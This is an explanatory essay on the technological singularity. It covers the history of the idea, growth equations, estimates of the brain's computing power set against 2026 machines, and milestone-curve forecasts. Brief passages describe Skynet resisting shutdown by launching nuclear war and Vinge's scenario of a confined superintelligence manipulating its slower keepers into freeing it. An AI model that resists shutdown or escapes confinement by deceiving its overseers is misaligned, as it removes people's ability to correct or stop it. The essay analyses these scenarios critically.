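# The technological singularity, machine takeover, and the limits set by complexity and energy

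## What is meant by a technological singularity and by a Skynet-style takeover?

The technological singularity is a predicted point after which technology changes human affairs so fast or so deeply that past experience is no longer a guide to the future. Most writers who expect it think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it. In the popular version, computers overtake the human brain and improve faster and faster, and people lose control of them, as they do of Skynet, the military computer system in the *Terminator* films. A common reply is that overtaking the brain would be one more milestone in history. Growing complexity needs more and more energy, so the growth has to end in a plateau or a collapse.

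People on the two sides often argue about different things. "Singularity" has had at least nine different meanings, and Skynet is only one rather odd scenario for how humans might lose control of machines.

### Where the idea came from

The expectation that machines would take over is older than the term "technological singularity". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes the British mathematician Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people would at some stage have "to expect the machines to take control".

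The term "singularity" comes from John von Neumann, a mathematician and computing pioneer who died in 1957. In an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on as before. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes close to every possible value. Ulam gives the remark one sentence, with nothing about intelligent machines. Just before it, he reports a different worry of von Neumann's, that people might one day lose all curiosity about science.

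The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism for a singularity. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he expected an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one, and he left open whether it would lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of humanity. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), gives the full argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.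 The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, and Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

Researchers now call Good's loop, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces more capable AI systems, recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which capability rises at a rapidly growing rate, but recursive self-improvement could also happen without one.

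Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, combined Good's mechanism with von Neumann's term "singularity". Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, wrote the essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four possible routes: a single computer could become superhumanly intelligent, a large computer network could do so, people could join so closely with their computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity because, without it, he thought people would get only a glut of technical riches.

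Vinge's essay, the most influential one in favour of the singularity, also describes what would happen if he were wrong, and this scenario is the plateau that critics of the singularity expect. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. People would have some very powerful machines but no way to improve them further. Vinge thought this would be the end of progress, though later generations might remember it as a golden age.

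The best-known dates come from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he expects an AI system to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, holding a text conversation that nobody can tell from a human's. He puts the singularity at around 2045. Much of his evidence is the price of computing. By his figures, the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months and had grown about 11,200-fold since his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. He argues that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design, an underlying pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns. In a Science Friday interview about the new book, he kept both dates, though he thought the first might come early.

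Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a merger of humans and AI. He expects tiny devices to connect human brains to computers in the cloud and multiply human intelligence millions of times, making AI an extension of people rather than a competitor. He stresses that the word is a metaphor and that he does not expect any rate of change to become infinite. Yet in the BBC Science Focus interview *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he described 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI", which is much closer to the popular story of a machine takeover.

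Kurzweil also distinguishes the singularity from the brain-capacity crossing, the point at which a machine performs as many operations per second as a human brain is estimated to perform. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed his 2005 reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). On his figures, each year's new computers would match all living human brains combined in the early 2030s, at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He said this would not yet be a singularity, because human intelligence would not have expanded enough. He placed the singularity in the mid-2040s, when a year's new computers would exceed the capacity of all human brains a billion times over. AI Impacts found it unclear why the threshold should be a billion, or why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough.

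### Nine meanings of one word

Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, sorted the literature into nine meanings, which many writers mix.

| Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better tools speed up the making of still better tools |
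| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones come into existence |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to foresee |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings growing payoffs and growing instability, until a crisis comes |
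| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is the moment at which it begins to slow |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity at a finite date |

Few people, if any, defend the last one. Two of the others matter a great deal here because neither involves a machine taking over.

Sandberg traces the inflexion-point meaning to the forecaster Theodore Modis, among others. On this view, change starts to slow once it reaches its fastest rate in history. Sandberg traces the complexity-disaster meaning to the physicists Didier Sornette and Geoffrey West. West and his colleagues built a model of growing cities in which wealth and innovation rise faster than population. Under the model's equation, unchecked growth would make a city infinitely large at a finite date. The modellers did not believe that any city would get there, because resources would run short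 first. Growth would then reverse, and the city would collapse unless some innovation lifted the limit and started a new cycle. Each cycle is shorter than the one before, so the innovations have to come faster and faster. Critics who say that growth will level off or collapse are therefore describing what other writers have already called a singularity.

Sandberg also distinguishes machines overtaking human intelligence from machine progress accelerating. Suppose machine intelligence rises at a constant rate while human intelligence stays the same. For a long time the machines seem uniformly stupid, because people are poor at telling apart levels of intelligence well below their own. Then machine intelligence passes through the narrow human range, which looks to onlookers like a sudden leap even though progress has not sped up.

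### What Skynet does, and what loss of control means

In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet is a defence network that a company called Cyberdyne Systems has built for the American military. It becomes intelligent, classes all humans as a threat and starts a nuclear war to exterminate them. *Terminator 2* (1991) explains how this happens. The military lets Cyberdyne's computers fly its stealth bombers, is pleased with the results, and then removes human decisions from strategic defence. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns rapidly and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet launches missiles at Russia, correctly expecting Russia to fire back at the United States, and three billion people die. In the third film (2003), the operators have no central machine to switch off because the software has spread across thousands of servers.

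Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that act among them. A takeover is the narrower case in which AI systems cause that state by seizing power against human wishes. A Skynet-style takeover is one that is sudden, deliberate and violent.

The broad version of a takeover does not require the conscious machines, hatred or missile strikes that make the films frightening. Loss of control could build up over decades, as companies and governments hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. Vinge's worry was closer to this. He thought that laws against building superhuman machines would fail, because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military edge, and a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. He also doubted that such machines could be safely confined. He compared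 their situation to that of a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

Skynet is also a poor illustration of a singularity, because its first attack does not require superhuman intelligence. It uses weapons that humans built and authority that humans gave it, and a much less capable computer with the same launch codes could have killed as many people. In the original story, the human resistance defeats Skynet in 2029. Kurzweil's merger of humans with machines, by contrast, is a singularity without a hostile machine.

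### Three ways to grow

Whether growth runs away or levels off depends on how its speed changes as the growing quantity gets larger. Three equations cover the main cases. In each, *x* is the quantity that grows (computing power, say), *t* is time, d*x*/d*t* is the speed at which *x* grows, and *k* is a constant.

**Exponential growth** follows the equation d*x*/d*t* = *kx*. The speed of growth is proportional to size, so the percentage growth rate and the doubling time are constant. The computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. At 1% interest a year, the balance doubles about every 70 years and eventually gets very large, but it is always finite.

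**Hyperbolic growth** follows the equation d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², so the percentage growth rate, *kx*, rises as *x* rises. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes five years, the next takes two and a half, then one and a quarter, and the infinite series of doublings fits into ten years. The solution is *x* = *x*₀/(1 − *kx*₀*t*), where *x*₀ is the starting value, and it has a mathematical singularity at *t* = 1/(*kx*₀), when *x* reaches infinity.

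**Logistic growth** follows the equation d*x*/d*t* = *kx*(1 − *x*/*M*), where *M* is the ceiling. While *x* is tiny compared with *M*, the bracketed term is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Growth is fastest at *x* = *M*/2, the inflection point of the S-curve. After that, the bracketed term shrinks towards zero and the curve flattens out just below *M*.

The table starts all three at 1, with *k* = 0.1 per year and a ceiling of 50 for the logistic curve.

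| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.63 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.0 | 2.39 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.63 |
| 20 | 7.39 | – | 6.55 |
| 40 | 54.6 | – | 26.4 |
| 80 | 2,981 | – | 49.2 |

The three columns stay within about 3% of one another for the first two years. The exponential and logistic columns are still that close in year 10, although the exponential column later reaches 2,981 and the logistic column never passes 50.

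Real forecasters have a harder task, because they do not know the constants and have to choose them to fit the data. For example, the hyperbolic column doubles from 1 to 2 between year 0 and year 5. An exponential curve with a doubling time of five years passes through the same end points and differs from the hyperbolic curve by at most about 6% in between. If the measurements have errors of that size, forecasters cannot tell from this one doubling whether the quantity will keep growing exponentially or reach infinity five years later.

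Felten, writing for CITP, saw no theoretical reason to expect a literal infinity, and added that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment under the post that the growth rate of the human population had itself risen, from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He agreed that growth rates cannot climb indefinitely, but thought most people would still call it a singularity if they rose very far above today's. Sandberg makes a similar argument. Physicists treat the infinities in equations for gravity as points where the theory stops applying. An infinity in a growth model likewise suggests that some other factor will take over near that date, and the change could still be drastic.

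### The two arguments, step by step

The popular argument can be called the runaway argument. It has three steps:

1. Machine processing surpasses that of the human brain.
2. Once it does, AI systems improve themselves and growth runs away. This is a technological singularity in the sense of an intelligence explosion.
3. Runaway growth ends human control, in the popular picture as suddenly and violently as in the films.

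The reply, which can be called the plateau argument, has four. It uses two terms from the study of past societies. Social complexity is the number of specialised parts, roles and institutions in a society, along with the organisation that holds them together. A collapse is a rapid, large loss of an established level of complexity.

1. Complexity costs energy, in societies and in their technology.
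2. As complexity grows, its cost rises faster than its benefit.
3. Growth therefore levels off along an S-curve or ends in a collapse.
4. The brain-capacity crossing is therefore a milestone in history and no more.

Somebody who holds the plateau argument can accept the crossing but dispute step 2 of the runaway argument. The crossing is measured in operations per second, but step 2 shifts to the ability to design machines, because Good's explosion begins with a machine that does this better than people. The plateau argument also has a gap between its last two steps. To conclude that the milestone is harmless because growth has a ceiling, one has to assume either that machines could escape human control only through runaway growth, or that the ceiling is too low for them to do so.

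## Have computers already passed the processing capacity of the human brain?

The runaway argument begins with machines surpassing the human brain in processing capacity. Checking whether this has happened requires expressing the speeds of computers and brains in the same unit. Manufacturers publish computer speeds, usually in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is an elementary calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Nobody can measure a brain's speed directly in this unit because, as far as anyone knows, brains do not work by doing such calculations. Researchers instead estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do the brain's work, and their estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand or more.

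### How researchers estimate the brain's capacity

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated the brain's processing capacity from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He started there because programmers had already written robot vision software that does a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. The software needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and scaling up by that factor gives 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second for the whole brain.

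The last step is the weakest because it assumes that brain tissue does as much work as an equal volume of retina. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec's account of his own forecasts, gives an earlier figure of 10 trillion, which he scaled up by number of neurons instead of volume. His 1998 figure also allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, and relied on efficient programs that would imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

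Another method counts synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. Moravec puts their number at 100 trillion. If each synapse passed on one signal a second, and a computer needed one operation to reproduce each signal's effect, matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. At a hundred signals a second, it would take 10¹⁶. Kurzweil's estimate of 10²⁶ for all living human brains also gives about 10¹⁶ per brain, assuming some ten billion people. The synapse method relies on guesses about firing rates and the operations each signal needs, and an error in either changes the estimate by the same factor.

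In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The one he trusted most adds up the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to do its tasks. It gave a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He gave less weight to scaling up from one part of the brain, as Moravec had done, because the retina and the visual cortex may be poor guides to the rest. A third method uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, so the brain's energy supply limits how much computing it could be doing. The fourth, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, is based on how much information brain cells send one another.

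He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there was a less than 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. These are estimates of what would suffice, and the true minimum could be lower because a computer need not work the way the brain does.

The range is so wide because neuroscientists know very little about how the brain processes information. They cannot record all the inputs to a single neuron at once, and they do not know what task most circuits perform. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of the connections since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's review nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one in a wide variety of situations.

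Better instruments might not be enough either. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017), who applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter every part of it, these methods failed to give a meaningful description of how it processed information. Because the evidence is so thin, experts' estimates depend heavily on their starting assumptions. Experts who begin with simple models and add detail only when they have to arrive at lower estimates than those who assume the brain's chemistry matters until somebody shows otherwise.

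### The estimates beside the machines of 2026

The table below ranks the brain estimates together with three machines.

The chip is NVIDIA's Rubin, a current AI processor. The supercomputer is LineShine in Shenzhen, China, which entered TOP500's June list of the world's fastest publicly known supercomputers in first place (TOP500, 2026) and was still first in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The largest AI installations are now much faster than anything on that list. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks them with satellite images and permits, ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest, with the computing power of 1.475 million of NVIDIA's older H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts an H100 as about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which gives Colossus 2 about 2.9 × 10²¹.

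| Brain estimate or machine | Operations per second | When the fastest machine passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's earlier estimate; low end of Carlsmith's range | 10¹³ | about 2001 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | about 2005 |
| Carlsmith: more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | about 2009 |
| **Rubin chip, 16-bit** | 4 × 10¹⁵ | |
| Kurzweil, worked out from his total for all brains | 10¹⁶ | about 2013 |
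| **Rubin chip, 8-bit** | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | |
| High end of Carlsmith's range | 10¹⁷ | about 2017 |
| **LineShine, 64-bit** | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | |
| Carlsmith: less than 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | March 2026 |
| **Colossus 2, 8-bit** | 2.9 × 10²¹ | |

The comparison is rough because Moravec counted instructions rather than floating-point operations, and because a chip calculates faster when it stores each number in fewer bits. The Rubin does more than four times as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, which is slower still.

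The years up to 2017 come from a trend line. The peak speed of the fastest supercomputer rose from 131 billion FLOP/s in 1993 to about 188 quadrillion (1.88 × 10¹⁷) in 2018, increasing tenfold roughly every four years. Individual machines were faster or slower than the trend, so each date could be off by a year or two.

The 2026 date comes from Epoch AI's record of the largest AI data centre. Reaching 10²¹ operations per second takes the equivalent of about 505,000 H100 chips, and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, passed that level on 23 March. Many of Epoch AI's computing figures are based on its power estimates, most of which it expects to be accurate to within a factor of 1.4. Because the record doubles every seven months, an error of that size would move the date by three or four months. The date would be later if capacity were measured in 16-bit arithmetic.

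By every estimate up to 10¹⁷, computers passed the brain's processing capacity between about nine and twenty-five years ago. Neither a machine takeover nor an intelligence explosion followed, so raw processing speed cannot set off either by itself. This is weaker evidence against the view that the brain needs 10²¹, because on that view computers passed it only this year. Anyone who thinks 10²¹ is still too low can put the date later, though perhaps not by much, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, in 16-bit arithmetic, for the leading system of 2030.

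Computers are still far short of Kurzweil's threshold for all human brains combined, 10²⁶ operations per second. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the data centres Epoch AI tracks have computing power equivalent to 15.8 million H100 chips, or about 3 × 10²² operations per second. Epoch AI thinks it covers a little under half of the world's AI computing, so the total may be nearer 7 × 10²², about 1/1,500 of the threshold. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate ITPro gives for sales of AI computing power, closing the gap would take about eight years. Kurzweil expected a single year's new computers to reach the threshold in the early 2030s, so his forecast would be a few years too early at worst. These figures don't show whether anything special would happen once computers reach it.

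### What a fast computer still lacks

Defenders of the singularity can fairly reply that they never thought speed was enough. Vinge's singularity begins with superhuman intelligence, however fast the hardware. Carlsmith notes that both Moravec and Kurzweil recognised the problem of writing the software, and that Kurzweil gave it a whole chapter of his 2005 book. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050.

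The hardware forecast has held up well. According to Carlsmith, a single NVIDIA V100 chip could perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2020 and cost about $10,000.

Moravec also explained why little would happen when computers first passed the brain's capacity. In 1998 the fastest supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and were close to his estimate of that capacity. Nobody would use one to imitate a single person when millions of real people were available for much less, so AI researchers would have to wait for the power to get cheap. I think this is a good reply. If what matters is when the capacity became affordable, the crossing happened around 2020 on Moravec's estimate rather than 2005, and we have about six uneventful years to learn from instead of twenty.

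Software also takes more computing power to create than to run. Developers train today's AI systems by running them repeatedly on examples and adjusting them. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A computer fast enough to run a program as capable as a brain could therefore be far too slow to train one. The dates in the table cover only running, and including training would make them later.

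The long wait for software is only partly reassuring. An article from the Foresight Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, raises the possibility that brain-scale hardware will already be cheap and plentiful when the "secret sauce" of AI arrives. Developers could then run many copies of the AI at once. By NVIDIA's specifications, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If one brain requires 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is enough for 160,000 brains.

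The number of brains is much lower when measured by memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. The Rubin chips in the same data centre hold 12,000 terabytes, enough for 120 brains, though the real number might be higher because identical copies could share much of their stored program. A single Rubin chip is forty times as fast as Moravec's estimate for the brain but has only about 1/350 of the memory. Moravec observed that computers had kept to roughly one byte of memory for each instruction per second throughout their history. The Rubin has about 1/14,000 of that memory for its speed, and he described machines of this type as fast but limited to small programs.

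Moving the data is another problem. If every synapse were active once a second, a computer would have to read 100 terabytes a second, and a Rubin chip can read 19.2. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes just to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

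A single chip has not caught up with the brain in memory and bandwidth, but a large data centre has, at least by Moravec's figures. Computers still lag in energy efficiency, since LineShine draws 42 megawatts and a brain about 20 watts.

### Would it be better to measure ability?

The second step of the runaway argument depends on which tasks machines can do, not on how fast they calculate. It would therefore make sense to say that machines have passed the human brain once they can do the full range of mental work that people do.

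Carlsmith suggests some sample tasks. One is to read a description of a complex software problem and write working code within an hour. Another is to review a paper submitted to *Nature* as well as an average reviewer would, within a week. A third is to get a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, within six hours.

These tasks set very different standards. The second requires the skill of an average expert, while hardly any human could pass the third. It is also hard to tell when a machine has passed. Carlsmith remarked in a note that it was perhaps debatable whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could already review a *Nature* paper, depending on one's opinion of peer review.

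The range of human abilities is the main difficulty in dating when machines overtake people. AI systems are far better than most people at some tasks and worse at others, so the date differs from task to task. If the definition requires every task, the date depends on the one that is hardest for machines, which may have no bearing on self-improvement or human control. Machines might be able to do all the dangerous things years before that date.

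Good's threshold is more useful than breadth for the runaway argument because it depends only on skill at designing machines. None of the brain estimates gives a date for reaching it.

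## Does long-run history point to a singularity in this century?

Some forecasters use the distant past to estimate when the singularity will happen. They see it as the next in a series of turning points that includes the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and they argue that such turning points have been getting closer together for billions of years. *The Singularity in Big History* presents today's rapid change as a continuation of this trend. If the trend continued, the time between turning points would shrink to zero by about 2030.

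The idea of a singularity this century is popular in Big History, a field that treats everything from the Big Bang to the present as a single story. Its scholars divide the story into thresholds. Farming is the seventh and the modern industrial world is the eighth, and some scholars expect a singularity to be the ninth. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reports that one of these scholars, Akop Nazaretyan, thinks the ninth will be much more profound than the seventh and eighth.

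The evidence for this argument is a list of dates, so the argument does not depend on AI. The next event could just as well be a breakthrough in biology or a catastrophe.

### From a list of events to a date

The forecaster Modis (2012) describes the best-known list of milestones in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He collected fifteen timelines of the history of the universe, with 302 entries in total. Many entries fell close together, so he grouped them into clusters and took the peak of each cluster as one milestone, which left 28. The first is the Big Bang, and the last, which he dated to 1995, is the Internet together with the sequencing of the human genome.

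The Internet came 45 years after the previous milestone, a cluster around 1950 that includes nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA. Modis assumed that all 28 milestones are equally important, and he defined a milestone's importance as the amount of change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change is therefore a constant divided by that time, so a shorter gap means a bigger change. Other writers measure complexity by the flow of energy through a system, but this method uses only dates.

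In his 2005 book, Kurzweil plotted the gaps between the milestones on Modis's list. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled his own list and converted each gap into a rate by dividing 1 by the gap's length in years. A 50-year gap, for example, gives a rate of 0.02 milestones per year.

Korotayev then did the same with both lists and fitted a hyperbola to each:

*y* = *C*/(*t*\* − *t*)

Here *y* is the number of milestones per year, *t* is the year, *C* is a constant, and *t*\* is the year in which the rate becomes infinite. R² measures how closely a curve follows the data, and a perfect fit has an R² of 1.

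| List | Milestones | *C* | Date of the infinity | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil | 27 | 2.05 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | 20 | 1.89 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

(The first list has 27 milestones because Kurzweil left out the Big Bang.)

Since *C* is close to 2, the gap after each milestone is about half of the time left until the singularity. By this formula, milestones should have been coming roughly once a century in 1829, with 200 years left, and roughly once a millennium in the year 29, with 2,000 years left.

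The table below compares some of the gaps in Modis's list with the gaps that Korotayev's formula gives.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Actual gap (years) | Gap by the formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life on Earth | 4 billion | 1.9 billion | 1.9 billion |
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 80 million | 102 million |
| *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 230,000 | 270,000 |
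| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 2,400 |
| Fall of Rome, invention of zero | 1,440 | 901 | 715 |
| Printing press, discovery of the New World | 539 | 316 | 277 |
| Steam engine, French and American revolutions | 223 | 123 | 123 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 100 | 50 | 63 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | – | 17 |

A formula with two constants matches every gap in the table to within about 30%, from nearly two billion years down to 45 years. People understandably find this impressive.

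### Why almost any list would fit

Much of the close fit comes from the way the graph is made. It plots the rate of milestones against the time left until the singularity, and both numbers come from the same list of dates. The gap after a milestone is part of the time left, so it can never be longer than the time left. In Modis's list, nearly every event is between 1.5 and 4 times as old as the next one, so the gap takes up between about a third and three quarters of the time left, whatever the events are. The time left runs from 10 billion years down to 79. Points in so narrow a band are bound to lie close to a straight line on a graph that covers such a wide range.

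The logarithmic scales also make the fit look better than it is. Each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten, and the data cover about eight steps, so a factor-of-two error moves a point by less than a third of a step. If the points were spread evenly and the curve typically missed the gaps by a factor of two, R² would still be about 0.98. Doubling the gap after the steam engine, for example, would move modern physics, radio and the car from 1900 to 2023.

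Modis made a related complaint when Kurzweil relied on a high correlation to show that American economic output was growing exponentially. He pointed out that a nearly vertical line and a nearly horizontal one are perfectly correlated, even though either would be a very poor fit to the other.

The billions of years of data also do very little to fix the date. Moving the singularity from 2029 to 2045 changes the interval between it and the invention of writing by 0.3%, and changes the interval since the origin of life by a negligible amount. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the last few milestones, which makes it sensitive to small choices. Panov calculated 2004 from his own list, while Korotayev got 2027 from the same list by a different method. Another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, had arrived at 1981. The American historian Henry Adams tried something similar in 1909,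 and his two versions gave 1921 and 2025.

People know more about recent events than about old ones, so any list of important events will be crowded near the end. This could explain the whole pattern. Modis raised this doubt about his own work and asked whether the crowding was "simply a matter of perception". Somebody had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook or the Internet was. If fading memory explains the crowding, forecasters in any century would predict a singularity shortly after their own time. Adams's predicted date of 1921 fits this explanation rather well, but his other date, 2025, does not.

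Modis (2025) later tried to answer the objection in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that people are unlikely to forget the greatest milestones. He adds that his forecasts depend mainly on the six most recent ones, from the Renaissance onward, and that nobody is likely to have overlooked anything of the highest importance in so short a period. This is a reasonable defence of the recent dates, but it means that the forecasts rest mainly on the five gaps between those milestones, not on a law that has held since the Big Bang.

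Korotayev has a better argument for taking the pattern seriously. He was sceptical at first, with many complaints about which events Modis and Panov had chosen and how they had dated them. He changed his mind because Modis, in Geneva, and Panov, in Moscow, had worked without knowing about each other, and their original lists had no sources in common. Their curves are almost identical even though the lists differ. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match. Modis includes the first flowering plants and the first orangutans, for instance, and Panov includes neither.

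This agreement supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. Because the two lists have so few events in common, the curve they share probably depends more on how people make lists than on what happened. Both men also published in the early 2000s, so a bias towards recent events would have given them similar dates.

Their choices could easily allow such a bias. Modis admits that only twelve of his fifteen timelines were independent. One consisted of his own guesses, he had to supply the dates for another, and one of his sources was a biology professor's online class assignment. He also changed his date for the domestication of fire from 325,000 years ago in his 2012 list to 700,000 in his 2025 list. In the 2012 list, farming starts 19,200 years ago, which Korotayev considers a misprint for 11,000. Neither discrepancy makes much difference on a logarithmic graph.

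### One list, two futures

A better test is whether the curves predicted anything. Modis fitted two curves to his milestones, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the rate of logistic growth. For both, he plotted change against the number of the milestone (first, second, third and so on) instead of the calendar year. The two curves gave very different forecasts for the next five milestones.

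| Milestone | If change keeps growing exponentially | If change follows an S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential forecast actually describes hyperbolic growth over calendar time, which is more extreme than exponential growth. Each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before, so each gap is less than half as long as the last. By 2022 there would have been a new milestone every six days, and within another year the amount of change would have been infinite. This is why Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling the trend exponential when the graph in Kurzweil's own book shows a hyperbola.

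Modis could not tell from his data which curve was right. The S-curve fitted slightly better, but he called this a weak argument, and he thought the exponential's date for the singularity could easily be off by more than twenty years.

Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update published about twenty years after the original exponential forecast, found no sign of the milestones due in 2008 (his revised date for the first one), 2015 and 2018. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, counted five milestones that should have arrived by then and had not. Korotayev's hyperbola, read literally, does little better. Half of the 34 years between 1995 and 2029 is 17, so the next milestone was due in about 2012, with others around 2020 and 2024.

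At that point Modis saw no reason to change his dates of 2033 and 2078. A curve through past dates cannot show what these milestones will be, but he suggested that the first might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps along with a human mission to Mars. For the second he proposed teleportation or the creation of life. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, one of his original sources, had offered two future milestones without dates. In the first, human activities devastate other species and the environment, and in the second, humans disappear.

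### Does AI count as a milestone?

After ChatGPT's release, Modis declared in his 2025 paper that AI was a milestone as important as the Internet or the printing press. He dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. He also drew up a new list of 14 milestones, all from human history, and found that complexity is now at its peak. He expects the next comparable milestone between 2050 and 2052, and the one after that between 2085 and 2092.

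If AI counts as a milestone, the latest gap between milestones is 28 years. The exponential had forecast 14 years, the hyperbola 17 and the S-curve 38. The S-curve was the closest, but the gap is much shorter than the previous one of 45 years, so milestones were still speeding up. Modis's new curve predicts a slowdown only in the future, with the gap after AI about as long as the one before it and later gaps longer. A milestone of the same rank in the 2030s would therefore be strong evidence against this forecast.

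If AI does not count, more than thirty years have passed since the last milestone, which would favour the S-curve and leave the 2033 forecast open. Counting the smartphone instead, which took off after 2007, would put a milestone very close to the exponential's first date. The same thirty years can therefore support any of the curves, depending on which milestones are counted.

In practice, Modis decides what goes on the list. He emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates in the sciences for help, and he names two who each suggested an addition or two, along with two other scientists. ChatGPT was one of the four main sources for the new list, supplying 25 milestones that he then checked and edited. The full label of the 14th milestone is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", although thirteen years earlier he had used Facebook as his example of how people overrate recent events.

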